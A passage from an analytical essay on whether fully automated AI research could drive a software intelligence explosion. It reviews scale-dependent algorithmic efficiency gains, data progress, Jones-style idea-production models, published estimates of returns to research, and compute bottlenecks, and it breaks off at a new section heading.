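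The gains also overlapped. The separate gains since the LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the researchers measured only 7.9-fold when they combined the changes in one model. Including generous estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text, and networks that activate only some of their parts at a time brings the total to about 76-fold. Ho's 2024 paper implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period, nearly 300 times as much.

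Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grows with scale because its loss falls faster as compute increases. By contrast, undoing four design changes introduced since 2017 reduced the transformer's efficiency by about the same factor at every size.

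Developers used to divide compute between larger models and more data according to a rule published in 2020. A 2022 paper corrected that rule, and the correction also saves more compute as training runs grow.

Extrapolated to a 2023 training run of about 10^22 arithmetic operations, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers is worth 352-fold, the corrected rule 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. Together that is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the gain, measured in doublings. For a training run a million times smaller, the total is only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. That is slower than Moore's law. (Cunningham and colleagues summarize the paper's rates as 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.)

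The measured growth rate depends on the baseline model. Suppose a developer keeps using the same modern transformer and only increases the compute each year. Its algorithmic efficiency grows by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, which falls further behind at each new scale, but doesn't grow at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. The developer has invented nothing new, so an exponential trend in measured efficiency doesn't prove a steady flow of new ideas.

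The study's main weakness is how far it extrapolates. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, so the frontier figures extend the fitted curves by about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in a slope become large errors in those figures. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs carefully, so better settings might narrow their gap with transformers. The study includes no experiments on data, and its account stops in 2023. Transformers' advantage over LSTMs does seem to grow with compute within the tested range, but the exact split of frontier gains is much less certain.

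### What happens when compute stops growing

The scale dependence of algorithmic gains matters for a software intelligence explosion because that scenario holds compute fixed. The standard assumption is that effective compute equals A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Under this assumption, a given improvement in A multiplies effective compute by the same factor whether or not T grows.

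Suppose instead that effective compute equals min(A, T) × T, where min means the smaller of the two. A is the best multiplier that known algorithms could deliver with enough compute. T is the developer's compute, in units chosen so that it also caps the multiplier the developer can actually use. In the example below, A and T both grow fourfold a year until T stops growing after year 2.

| Year | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
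|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 256 | 256 |
| 3 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 | 256 |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 4,096 | 256 |

The columns are identical for the first two years, so data from that period couldn't show which formula is right. Once compute stops growing, the first formula still gives fourfold growth a year and the second gives none. In the second case, researchers keep inventing algorithms, but those algorithms need more compute than anyone has, so they don't produce better AI researchers and the feedback loop stalls, however productive the research is. Almost all the historical data resemble years 0 to 2, when compute was still growing. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year.

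The second formula is an extreme case and probably too pessimistic. The scale-independent improvements in the study work at any level of compute, and even a scale-dependent algorithm can be a large gain for a developer whose compute is fixed but already large. A company using 10^22 operations to train LSTMs could have become hundreds of times more efficient by switching to transformers, without any more compute. It would then have needed another discovery of that size to keep improving. Ho also observes that models improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which would be impossible under the strict version of the formula.

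Another reply is that researchers may have found algorithms that work better at scale because they expected to have more compute every year. A method that worked well at ten times their current compute was worth pursuing, since they would soon have that much. If compute had been fixed, they would have looked for methods that worked best at the scale they had, and they might have found more of them. If so, the past mix of discoveries would be a poor guide to what automated researchers could find on fixed hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly distinguishes the tractable questions about scale from the question people ultimately care about, which is whether *future* algorithms could drive a takeoff with total compute held constant.

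The reply is plausible but untested, and one fact counts against it. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the papers that first explored many of these innovations used models not much larger than those in their own experiments. Those researchers were therefore well placed to notice large gains at small scale, and the known gains at that scale came to about 20-fold in eleven years. But today's frontier budgets are far larger, and nobody has measured how many unexploited improvements exist at that scale.

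### Data as a hidden input

Efficiency can also improve because developers train on better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Llama 2, which Meta trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with the later Qwen3, whose training data included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. He argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from developers learning to train on data that resembles the benchmarks.

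Some of that data also leaves out compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capability with 3 percent of the training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency ignores the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation can't fully explain the fast progress, though, since Ho's 2025 paper excluded distilled models and still found sixfold growth.

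Patel and Han tested Millidge's claim by training small models on combinations of published model recipes and public data collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, 10^19 operations, switching from 2019 to 2025 data was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and switching from 2019 to 2025 recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Making both changes together gives the 1.57-fold annual rate, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, but Patel and Han still conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. At a smaller budget, the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores.

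The result supports Millidge for small models, but the balance between data and model design could be different at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so poor data hurts it more, while a large model can absorb nearly everything. According to the paper, many improvements in model design also exist to keep very large training runs from breaking down, so small experiments show little of their benefit.

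If most gains come from data, research talent alone may not sustain the feedback loop. In Patel and Han's results, efficiency doubles about every 18 months when data and recipes both improve, and about every 39 months when only the recipes do. Most of their datasets are also selections from the same archive of web pages, and selecting more carefully from a fixed archive can yield only limited gains. AI developers now spend billions of dollars on data, including environments where models practice tasks, and some of that money pays for human knowledge that an automated lab would still have to obtain.

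The case against a hard limit is that much of this work is easy to automate. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with pointing out that automated researchers could improve data by training on different selections and keeping what works. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers arguments for strong data bottlenecks, including the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, and concludes that data bottlenecks would slow an explosion but not stop it. Much depends on whether synthetic data, which automated researchers could produce themselves, can replace new human data. Patel and Han call this a crucial question but didn't test it.

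## The condition under which better algorithms outrun harder ideas

Whether AI research has a feedback exponent above 1 depends on how much a larger workforce speeds up discovery and on how quickly discoveries get harder to make. Most of the recent models represent both effects with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed for whole economies.

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, was objecting to theories in which an economy's growth rate rises with the size of its research effort. The historical record of industrialized countries didn't fit them. His alternative, with R for research effort and δ for a constant, is

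dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

In Jones's work, A is a stock of ideas and R is the number of researchers. In models of AI, A is usually algorithmic efficiency. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ × R^λ × A^(−β), which rises with research effort and falls as efficiency improves. (Some papers write φ for 1 − β.)

### Duplication and difficulty

The duplication parameter, λ, determines how much the pace of discovery rises when more researchers work at the same time. If an AI company doubles its research staff overnight, some of the new people will run experiments that their colleagues are already running, and others will have to wait for results before they can start. The pace of discovery would double if λ were 1, but it rises by only about 52 percent if λ is 0.6, since 2^0.6 is about 1.52.

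The idea-difficulty parameter, β, describes how earlier discoveries affect later ones. Each discovery can be made only once, so easy gains get used up. Tadepalli gives two examples that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate from a given research effort by 29 percent.

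When β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries make the next gain easier in absolute terms, but not by enough to keep the percentage gain constant. When β is above 1, even absolute gains get harder. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) puts β at about 3 for the US economy and about 0.2 for the density of computer chips, assuming λ is 1 in both cases.

### Research by people alone

If the human workforce stays the same size and AI doesn't help, R is constant and the feedback exponent is 1 − β. For any positive β this is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. With β at 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before.

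For growth to stay exponential, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so that the two effects cancel. The growth rate of efficiency then equals r times the growth rate of research effort, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. If efficiency is to triple every year, research effort has to grow 2.5-fold a year when r is 1.2 and 3.7-fold when r is 0.83.

Research productivity can fall a long way in a field where returns to research, as measured by r, are high. Thorstad cites the eighteenfold fall in semiconductor research productivity as evidence against an intelligence explosion. But in the data Jones reports, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled only a little over four times, so r was about 5.

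### Closing the loop

Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that R counts only AI researchers. Ord sets their total labor equal to C × A, where C is the compute that runs them. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. Substituting C × A for R gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

The feedback exponent is now 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues describe this exponent as the sum of two feedback loops. One runs directly from existing algorithms to new ones and contributes 1 − β, and the other runs through the AI workforce and contributes λ. Neither contribution has to exceed 1 on its own, as long as the sum does. Full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion, as Good assumed it would, because the sum can still be below 1.

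The amount of compute, which is fixed, affects only the constant at the front of the equation. With λ at 0.6, a company with ten times as many chips would make progress about four times as fast, but whether its progress accelerated would depend on the same condition.

For growth to be hyperbolic, each doubling of cumulative research effort must produce more than one doubling of efficiency. Suppose there is no duplication and r is 1.2. By the time cumulative effort has doubled, efficiency has risen 2.3-fold, and so has the workforce. Doubling cumulative effort again takes twice as much work, but 2.3 times as many researchers are available to do it, so it takes 13 percent less time. If r were 0.83, the workforce would have grown only 1.8-fold and the next doubling would take longer. With duplication, the number of efficiency doublings also depends on how fast effort is growing, but the threshold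 is still one.

### Two cases

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). Take λ as 0.6 in two cases that differ only in how quickly ideas get harder to find:

- With β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and the feedback exponent is 1.1. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 7 percent.
- With β at 0.72, r is 0.83 and the feedback exponent is 0.88. Each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 8 percent.

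The table follows both cases over a millionfold gain in efficiency. The middle row has the same r as the first but no duplication.

| λ and β | r | Growth rate after a 32-fold gain | After a 1,000-fold gain | After a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 times the start | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 and 0.83 | 1.2 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.6 and 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.66 times | 0.44 times | 0.19 times |

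The equation has a vertical asymptote in both cases where r is 1.2, but the acceleration is gentle at first. With λ at 0.6, efficiency has to improve a thousandfold before progress is twice as fast as at the start, and ten-billionfold before it is ten times as fast. Physical limits could easily end the process before then.

The *ratio* of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, but the *difference* between them, which is harder to estimate, determines how sharply. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that the most reliable estimates are usually of the ratio. Its default values for software, λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, give a ratio of 1.25 but an acceleration of only about 6 percent per doubling. It also allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in β.

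The same problem affects the estimate by Chan and colleagues that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, averaged from earlier estimates for three areas of AI. The difference of 0.39 means that the growth rate rises by 31 percent per doubling and reaches ten times its starting level after about 8.5 doublings. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. Jones's equation allows this, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers duplicate one another's work, and both Ord and Tadepalli cap λ at 1. With λ at 1 and the same ratio of λ to β, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. With λ at 0.6, it takes about three years.

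### The knife edge

Growth is exactly exponential in this model only if λ equals β. If λ is 0.6, growth eventually explodes with a β of 0.59 and slows down with a β of 0.61. Economists call this a knife edge and tend to distrust theories that depend on one. Jones, for example, doubts that rising education could replace a growing number of researchers as a source of steady growth. That would work only if someone whose parents had twice as much human capital learned twice as much per hour.

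Growth would look exponential even if β were slightly above or below the value that makes it exactly exponential, because measurements of algorithmic efficiency are too imprecise to show the difference. With β at 0.59, growth is only 15 percent faster after a millionfold gain in efficiency, and with β at 0.61 it is only 13 percent slower.

With fixed compute, exponential growth in efficiency requires r to be exactly 1. If compute grows at a steady rate, however, any r below 1 eventually produces exponential growth, with efficiency growing at r/(1 − r) times the rate of compute. For example, if r is 0.83 and compute doubles once a year, efficiency eventually doubles about five times a year. This growth isn't self-sustaining, because it depends on adding chips. A forecast of exponential growth is therefore much more plausible for a company that keeps buying chips than for one with a fixed stock.

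Even with fixed compute, whether exponential growth is a knife edge depends on the form of the equation. A power law has a single exponent, which is always above, below or exactly at 1. Ord points out that exponential growth looks vanishingly unlikely only if we assume a power law and imagine drawing its exponent at random. Other forms allow other outcomes, such as double exponential growth when A grows at a rate of A × log A.

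Eth and Davidson defend Jones's form by arguing that if each idea improves software by some percentage, and researchers find the easier ideas first, then steady exponential progress should need exponentially growing cumulative effort. Many industries show a similar pattern, with costs falling by a fixed percentage for every doubling of cumulative production. They concede that most of this evidence is speculative or indirect, and that a mistake here could overturn their analysis. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, recommends the equation only for quantities that would eventually grow exponentially if research effort did. It warns that for some measures of efficiency, it may be unclear whether A should be the measure itself, its logarithm or its exponential.

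### What the condition assumes

The threshold of 1 also depends on research effort doubling whenever efficiency doubles. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises research effort by s percent instead, the feedback exponent becomes 1 + sλ − β, and the threshold for r becomes 1/s. If s is one half, r must be above 2. If r is 1.2, a doubling of efficiency has to raise research effort by more than 78 percent. We therefore need to estimate s as well as r. Cunningham and colleagues split s into two parts that they think researchers could measure separately: the effect of efficiency on AI capabilities and the effect of capabilities on research effort.

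The simple condition that r exceeds 1 relies on several assumptions that need evidence:

- *AI can do every part of the research.* If some tasks still need people, doubling the AI workforce less than doubles research effort. Tadepalli objects to starting from full automation, and instead derives a condition from the speed at which AI takes over research tasks, which is already observable.
- *More copies can replace better researchers.* Tadepalli notes that, if researchers are interchangeable units, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible. However, the objection can also favor an explosion. Chan and colleagues point out that if crowds of mediocre researchers can't replace a brilliant one, then making each AI more capable could add more to research effort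 than the equation allows.
- *Efficiency in training has the same effect as efficiency in running models.* More efficient training gives a company a more capable model rather than more copies of the same one, and Chan and colleagues call the assumption that this adds to the workforce in the same proportion "potentially questionable".
- *Experiments don't need more compute.* The derivation counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. If they also need chips to test their ideas, a fixed stock of chips could hold them back.
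- *The parameters stay constant.* λ could fall as the workforce grows far beyond any that economists have studied, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence. β could rise as the remaining improvements run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, and so can never become more than twice as efficient. At the physical limit, as Eth and Davidson note, r must be zero. An r above 1 at the moment of full automation would therefore show that progress was about to accelerate, but not how long the acceleration would last.

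## What studies of research returns have found

No company has fully automated its AI research, so nobody can yet observe the returns to automated research. The existing estimates of r come from periods when people did the research, and most are calculated with a single division.

On a steady path, where efficiency and research effort both grow at constant rates, efficiency grows r times as fast as effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, by that of research effort, g_R:

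r = g_A / g_R

If a field's efficiency doubles every year and its research effort doubles every two years, dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of 2. This calculation doesn't require separate values for λ and β, which can't be determined from steady growth. When efficiency and research effort both grow exponentially, a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.25 fits the data exactly as well as a λ of 1 with a β of 0.5.

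The method requires a period when research effort was growing. Tadepalli uses a period when AI companies were hiring quickly and AI did only a small share of the research.

### The US economy and computer chips

Bloom, Jones and colleagues made this kind of measurement well known with *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For the US economy as a whole, their A is total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital. They measured research effort by dividing investment in intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college, a stand-in for researchers' wages.

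According to *Estimating Idea Production*, research effort measured in this way grew by 5.15 percent a year from 1948 to 2014, and productivity grew by 1.41 percent. Dividing productivity growth by research growth gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues got about 0.32 by assuming that λ is 1 and calculating β from how much the growth produced by each unit of research fell as productivity rose.

Bloom and colleagues also found the eighteenfold fall in semiconductor research productivity that Thorstad cites. Even so, r for chips is about 5, roughly 15 times its value for the whole economy, so an average over other fields would be a poor guide to AI.

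The productivity estimate is also less certain than it looks. *Estimating Idea Production* fitted the same data with a model that allows random fluctuations and found an r of about 0.25, close to the original estimate. But the fit couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean research effort has no effect on productivity. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, and by the paper's rule of thumb, 67 years of such data provide only about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately.

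This result probably arises because the series are too smooth to show the effect of research, or because investment in intellectual property is a poor measure of the research that raises productivity. Either explanation is more plausible than research being useless. Both problems also affect estimates for AI.

### Chess engines and other software

The best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. *Estimating Idea Production* uses 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024. Stockfish's developers know how much a faster computer raises the engine's rating, so the paper can convert rating gains into efficiency, with about 99 points equal to a doubling of efficiency. It measures research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the platform where developers try out changes, without accounting for the number of people involved.

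The best fit has a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15). Testing and efficiency didn't rise in parallel, so the data provide some evidence that effort matters (p = 0.004). The estimate of r is clearly above zero but not clearly below 1.

Dividing Stockfish's 55 percent annual growth in efficiency by its 23 percent annual growth in testing would give an estimated return of 2.4. In the fitted equation, however, 23 percent growth in testing can sustain only about 19 percent growth in efficiency. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, so it wasn't on a steady path, and the simple ratio overstates returns because it includes the temporary excess growth.

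The paper also covers four fields but has only one average rate of progress for each. It measures effort by counting the people who have published papers on the subject. With so little data, the results depend partly on a prior, which is the range of values researchers consider plausible before looking at the evidence. The prior for r has a median of 1 and a 90 percent range of 0.03 to 37.5.

After taking the data into account, the median estimate is 1.44 for computer vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning (where efficiency means how little practice a system needs), and 1.08 for linear programming, a standard optimization method. The highest median, 3.54, is for SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. That figure has a weak basis because the paper assumes that SAT solvers double in efficiency every two years. It bases this assumption on an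 earlier study, which reported that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and on the fact that hardware doubles about every two years.

These data barely constrain λ and β separately. For computer vision, the 90 percent range for λ runs from 0.29 to 6. Estimates this imprecise can produce a λ above 1, like the one Chan and colleagues use.

### From computer vision to AI research

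Eth and Davidson consider the computer vision result more relevant to frontier AI than the results for chess, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers or linear programming. They also roughly estimate r for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithms became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the US grew by around 7 percent a year. That gives an r of about 4, though they call the assumptions behind the estimate questionable.

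They then raise their estimate to account for two things that training efficiency leaves out. Improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds, multiply the gains from better training and might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess is an r of about 1 to 4, which is a judgment, not a statistical interval. They lower this to about 0.5 to 2 to account for fixed hardware. The geometric midpoint of that range is 1.

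Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts from the same computer vision estimate and gives a number for each adjustment.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
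| Multiply by 1.45 | Fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompting add further gains | 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | Experimental compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers can no longer look for algorithms that work only at new hardware scales | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Returns get worse as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

Several of these numbers have little evidence behind them. The doubling for capability is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how long efficiency took to double in image recognition. Epoch AI estimated 9 months, while OpenAI, which tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, estimated 16 months.

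Davidson and Houlden's final 1.2 results from large adjustments in opposite directions. The upward adjustments alone would have given about 4, and the downward ones alone about 0.4. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 is simply a factor of three on either side of the median. It implies a roughly 60 percent chance that r is above 1.

They also define r slightly differently, multiplying λ/β by the share of software progress that comes from research labor, which they put at one half. They attribute the rest to experimental compute. Their r of 1.2 therefore corresponds to a λ/β of 2.4. The threshold for acceleration is still 1, because their r already accounts for compute.

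### Language models

Language models are the most relevant case, but the amount of research that went into them is hard to measure. Tadepalli lists two estimates of r that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025, using the number of papers to measure research effort. Their estimate is 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09.

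In his own estimate, Tadepalli measures research input by company headcount. OpenAI's headcount grew about 2.3-fold a year, and headcount across AI labs has grown about 2.4-fold a year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. He puts the continuous growth rate of headcount at 0.86 a year. He combines four estimates of efficiency growth into a rate of 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07. When he varies the inputs over their plausible ranges, 95 percent of the results lie between 0.45 and 2.52, and 56 percent are above 1.

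The four efficiency estimates would give very different answers on their own:

- The falling price of running models at a fixed level of performance gives an r of 1.36.
- Pretraining efficiency gives 1.15.
- Computer vision gives 1.07.
- Gains in language models that don't depend on the scale of training give 0.10.

The last figure is the most relevant if fixed compute rules out any further gains from algorithms that work better at scale. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how much r depends on which improvements would continue without more chips.

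Much of the gap between 1.89 and 1.07 probably comes from how research effort is measured. If pretraining efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year, in line with one of Tadepalli's inputs, an r of 1.89 would mean that effort grew only about 1.7-fold a year. Headcount at the leading companies grew much faster than that.

### Most of the ranges include 1

| Source | Field | Measure of research effort | Central r | Range |
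|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Computer chess | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | SAT solvers | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
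| Eth and Davidson | AI software | Mostly numbers of researchers | – | 1 to 4 (0.5 to 2 with fixed hardware) |
| Forethought | AI software | Researchers, adjusted for compute | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | AI software | Company staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

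Only two ranges are entirely above 1, the one for SAT solvers and Ho and Whitfill's for language models, and none is entirely below 1. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the chess estimate, which has the best data, is below 1. These studies therefore make an acceleration plausible but don't show that it is more likely than a slowdown.

Several of the estimates in the table also rely on the same result. A 2022 study found that the compute needed for a given performance in computer vision halves every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. *Estimating Idea Production* uses that result for its computer vision estimate. Eth and Davidson and Forethought both start from that estimate, and Tadepalli uses it as one of his four inputs. If the growth in authors stays the same, simple division gives an r of 3.3 for a halving time of 4 months, 0.5 for 25 months, and 0.8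 for OpenAI's 16 months.

### What counts as research effort

Papers, authors and staff are all imperfect measures of research effort, and the errors can push r in either direction. An AI company uses ideas from universities and neighboring fields, so its own headcount is too narrow a measure. *Estimating Idea Production* points out that in a young field, a narrow measure often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Dividing by the faster growth rate makes r too low. If all the research relevant to language models grew only 1.5-fold a year, for example, Tadepalli's rate of efficiency growth would give an r of 2.3 instead of 1.07.

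The case for using headcount anyway is that outside ideas may contribute little until a frontier company makes them work at scale. The estimate of r also depends on how staff productivity has changed. If recent hires are less productive than earlier ones, effort has grown more slowly than headcount and the true r is higher, but if better tools have made everyone more productive, effort has grown faster and r is lower. Tadepalli assumes that AI contributed little to research during the period he studied, an assumption that will become harder to defend as AI does more of the work.

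Researchers could try several measures of research effort and keep the one that best explains the pace of progress, but *Estimating Idea Production* reports that often none of them does significantly better than assuming effort has no effect. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because they couldn't construct a measure of effort that covered all the relevant research, which ranged from electric generators to LEDs.

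Progress may also increase research effort, if people move into a field because it is progressing quickly. *Estimating Idea Production* doesn't correct for this even in the chess data, and it warns that the resulting error could go in either direction. The usual remedy is to find something that affects progress only by changing research effort, but the paper doesn't find a suitable candidate.

### Short records and unsteady growth

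Most of the estimates assume steady growth, which tends to make r too high if a field was improving faster than its growth in effort could sustain. This happened with Stockfish, where simple division gives nearly three times the fitted value. Division also gives a higher figure than the median in all four other fields in *Estimating Idea Production*, including linear programming, where it gives 1.51 instead of 1.08. Part of that difference may come from the prior, which pulls the medians toward 1.

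Simple division can work well even without perfectly steady growth, if research effort keeps rising and λ is large enough. But the fitted λ for chess is only 0.39. If λ for AI research is similar, and efficiency has recently grown faster than hiring could sustain, Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 is too high.

Tadepalli's two growth rates also come from different periods. He measures hiring mostly since late 2022, but his main efficiency data cover April 2024 to November 2025, and his pretraining data stop in 2023. He acknowledges the mismatch. If companies hired more slowly before 2022, dividing the older efficiency growth by the recent hiring rate makes r too low.

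Longer records would help only if research effort varied independently of efficiency. With a single growth rate for a field, researchers can't test whether the equation fits. *Estimating Idea Production* defends its estimates as better than simple division, which has the same weakness and others. For computer vision, even one observation narrowed a prior range of about three orders of magnitude to a factor of three. But the narrower range assumes the equation is correct, so it understates the real uncertainty.

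### Capability gains and growing compute

Eth and Davidson argue that measuring efficiency alone understates the returns. They say AI became economically useful over the past decade mainly because it could do new things, and much less because old tasks became cheaper. Developers turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT by training it to hold a helpful conversation and giving it a simple interface, and a measure of training compute would not capture most of that improvement.

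This is a good reason to think r is higher than the efficiency data suggest, but it doesn't justify a particular correction. Doubling r to account for capability requires an estimate of how many more researchers a given improvement in researcher quality is worth, and that estimate comes from small experiments, which are weak evidence about frontier AI. In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, doing an existing task better counts as efficiency, and the ability to do new tasks is a separate condition for an explosion. Progress on new tasks therefore can't make up for low returns on efficiency.

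Accounting for growth in compute, by contrast, lowers the estimates. Experimental compute rose along with the number of researchers, so a study that counts only people credits them with progress that extra chips made possible. Eth and Davidson halve their range to account for this, and Forethought's two hardware adjustments together reduce r from 4 to 1.7. The right correction depends on how well researchers can replace experiments with better ideas, and its size alone could determine whether r is above or below 1.

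### Whether past returns will last

Even a perfect estimate of past returns might not hold for an automated lab, because r must eventually fall. The computer vision data cover about 13 doublings of efficiency, and the linear programming data only about three. An acceleration lasting dozens of doublings would go far beyond the range of either dataset.

Forethought notes that returns diminish faster in most fields than they have in software, so returns in software may start to diminish faster too. Its last adjustment assumes that r falls by the same amount for each tenfold gain in efficiency and reaches zero after ten such gains. Nobody has tested that assumption. Instead, r could stay high for a long time and then collapse, or most of its decline could come early.

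Eth and Davidson reply that the limit is unlikely to be just above the first AI systems that can do all AI research. Humans were merely the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and those systems would probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up. They add that the sooner full automation arrives, the less r will have fallen by then. These are good reasons to expect plenty of room for improvement, but r can fall below 1 long before progress reaches the limit. If r starts at 1.2 and falls by an equal amount with each doubling, reaching 0 at the limit, it reaches 1 after only a sixth of the remaining doublings.

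## Whether compute limits what more researchers can achieve

An automated lab with a fixed stock of chips would soon have far more researchers per chip than any AI company has ever had. Skeptics expect most of those researchers to spend their time waiting for experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson sets out the skeptics' argument before answering it. It runs roughly like this:

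1. AI research is empirical. Nobody can tell by thinking alone whether a new method works, so progress needs experiments.
2. Experiments need compute.
3. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips doesn't grow.
4. Better planning gets more out of the same chips, but only up to a point.
5. Ideas get harder to find, so each further gain takes more experiments than the last.
6. Conclusion: once the experiments are as good as planning can make them, extra researchers add almost nothing and progress slows down.

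Without premise 5, a lab that had perfected its experiments could continue at the same high speed. Most of the dispute is about premise 4, because nobody knows how far thinking can replace experiments.

### A ceiling on research effort

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let L stand for research labor, which is the thinking done by people and AI systems, and K for experimental compute. The usual formula combines them into research effort, R:

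R = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for a shortage of chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements. At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. (Much of this literature writes ρ for the exponent (σ − 1)/σ, so a ρ of −0.2 is a σ of 0.83.)

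If compute stays at 1 and σ is below 1, the labor term shrinks to zero as labor grows without limit, because the exponent on labor is negative, and only the compute term remains. With equal weights, research effort can therefore never exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its starting level. The table shows how quickly it approaches that limit.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
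|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

The bottom three rows are almost the same at ten times the labor, so a company that had expanded its research labor tenfold would struggle to tell whether its ceiling was 32, 1,024 or infinite.

Davidson treats these figures as limits on the pace of progress itself, which assumes that λ, the duplication parameter, is 1. If λ is 0.6, a 32-fold rise in research effort makes progress only eight times as fast.

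### Why the acceleration has to end

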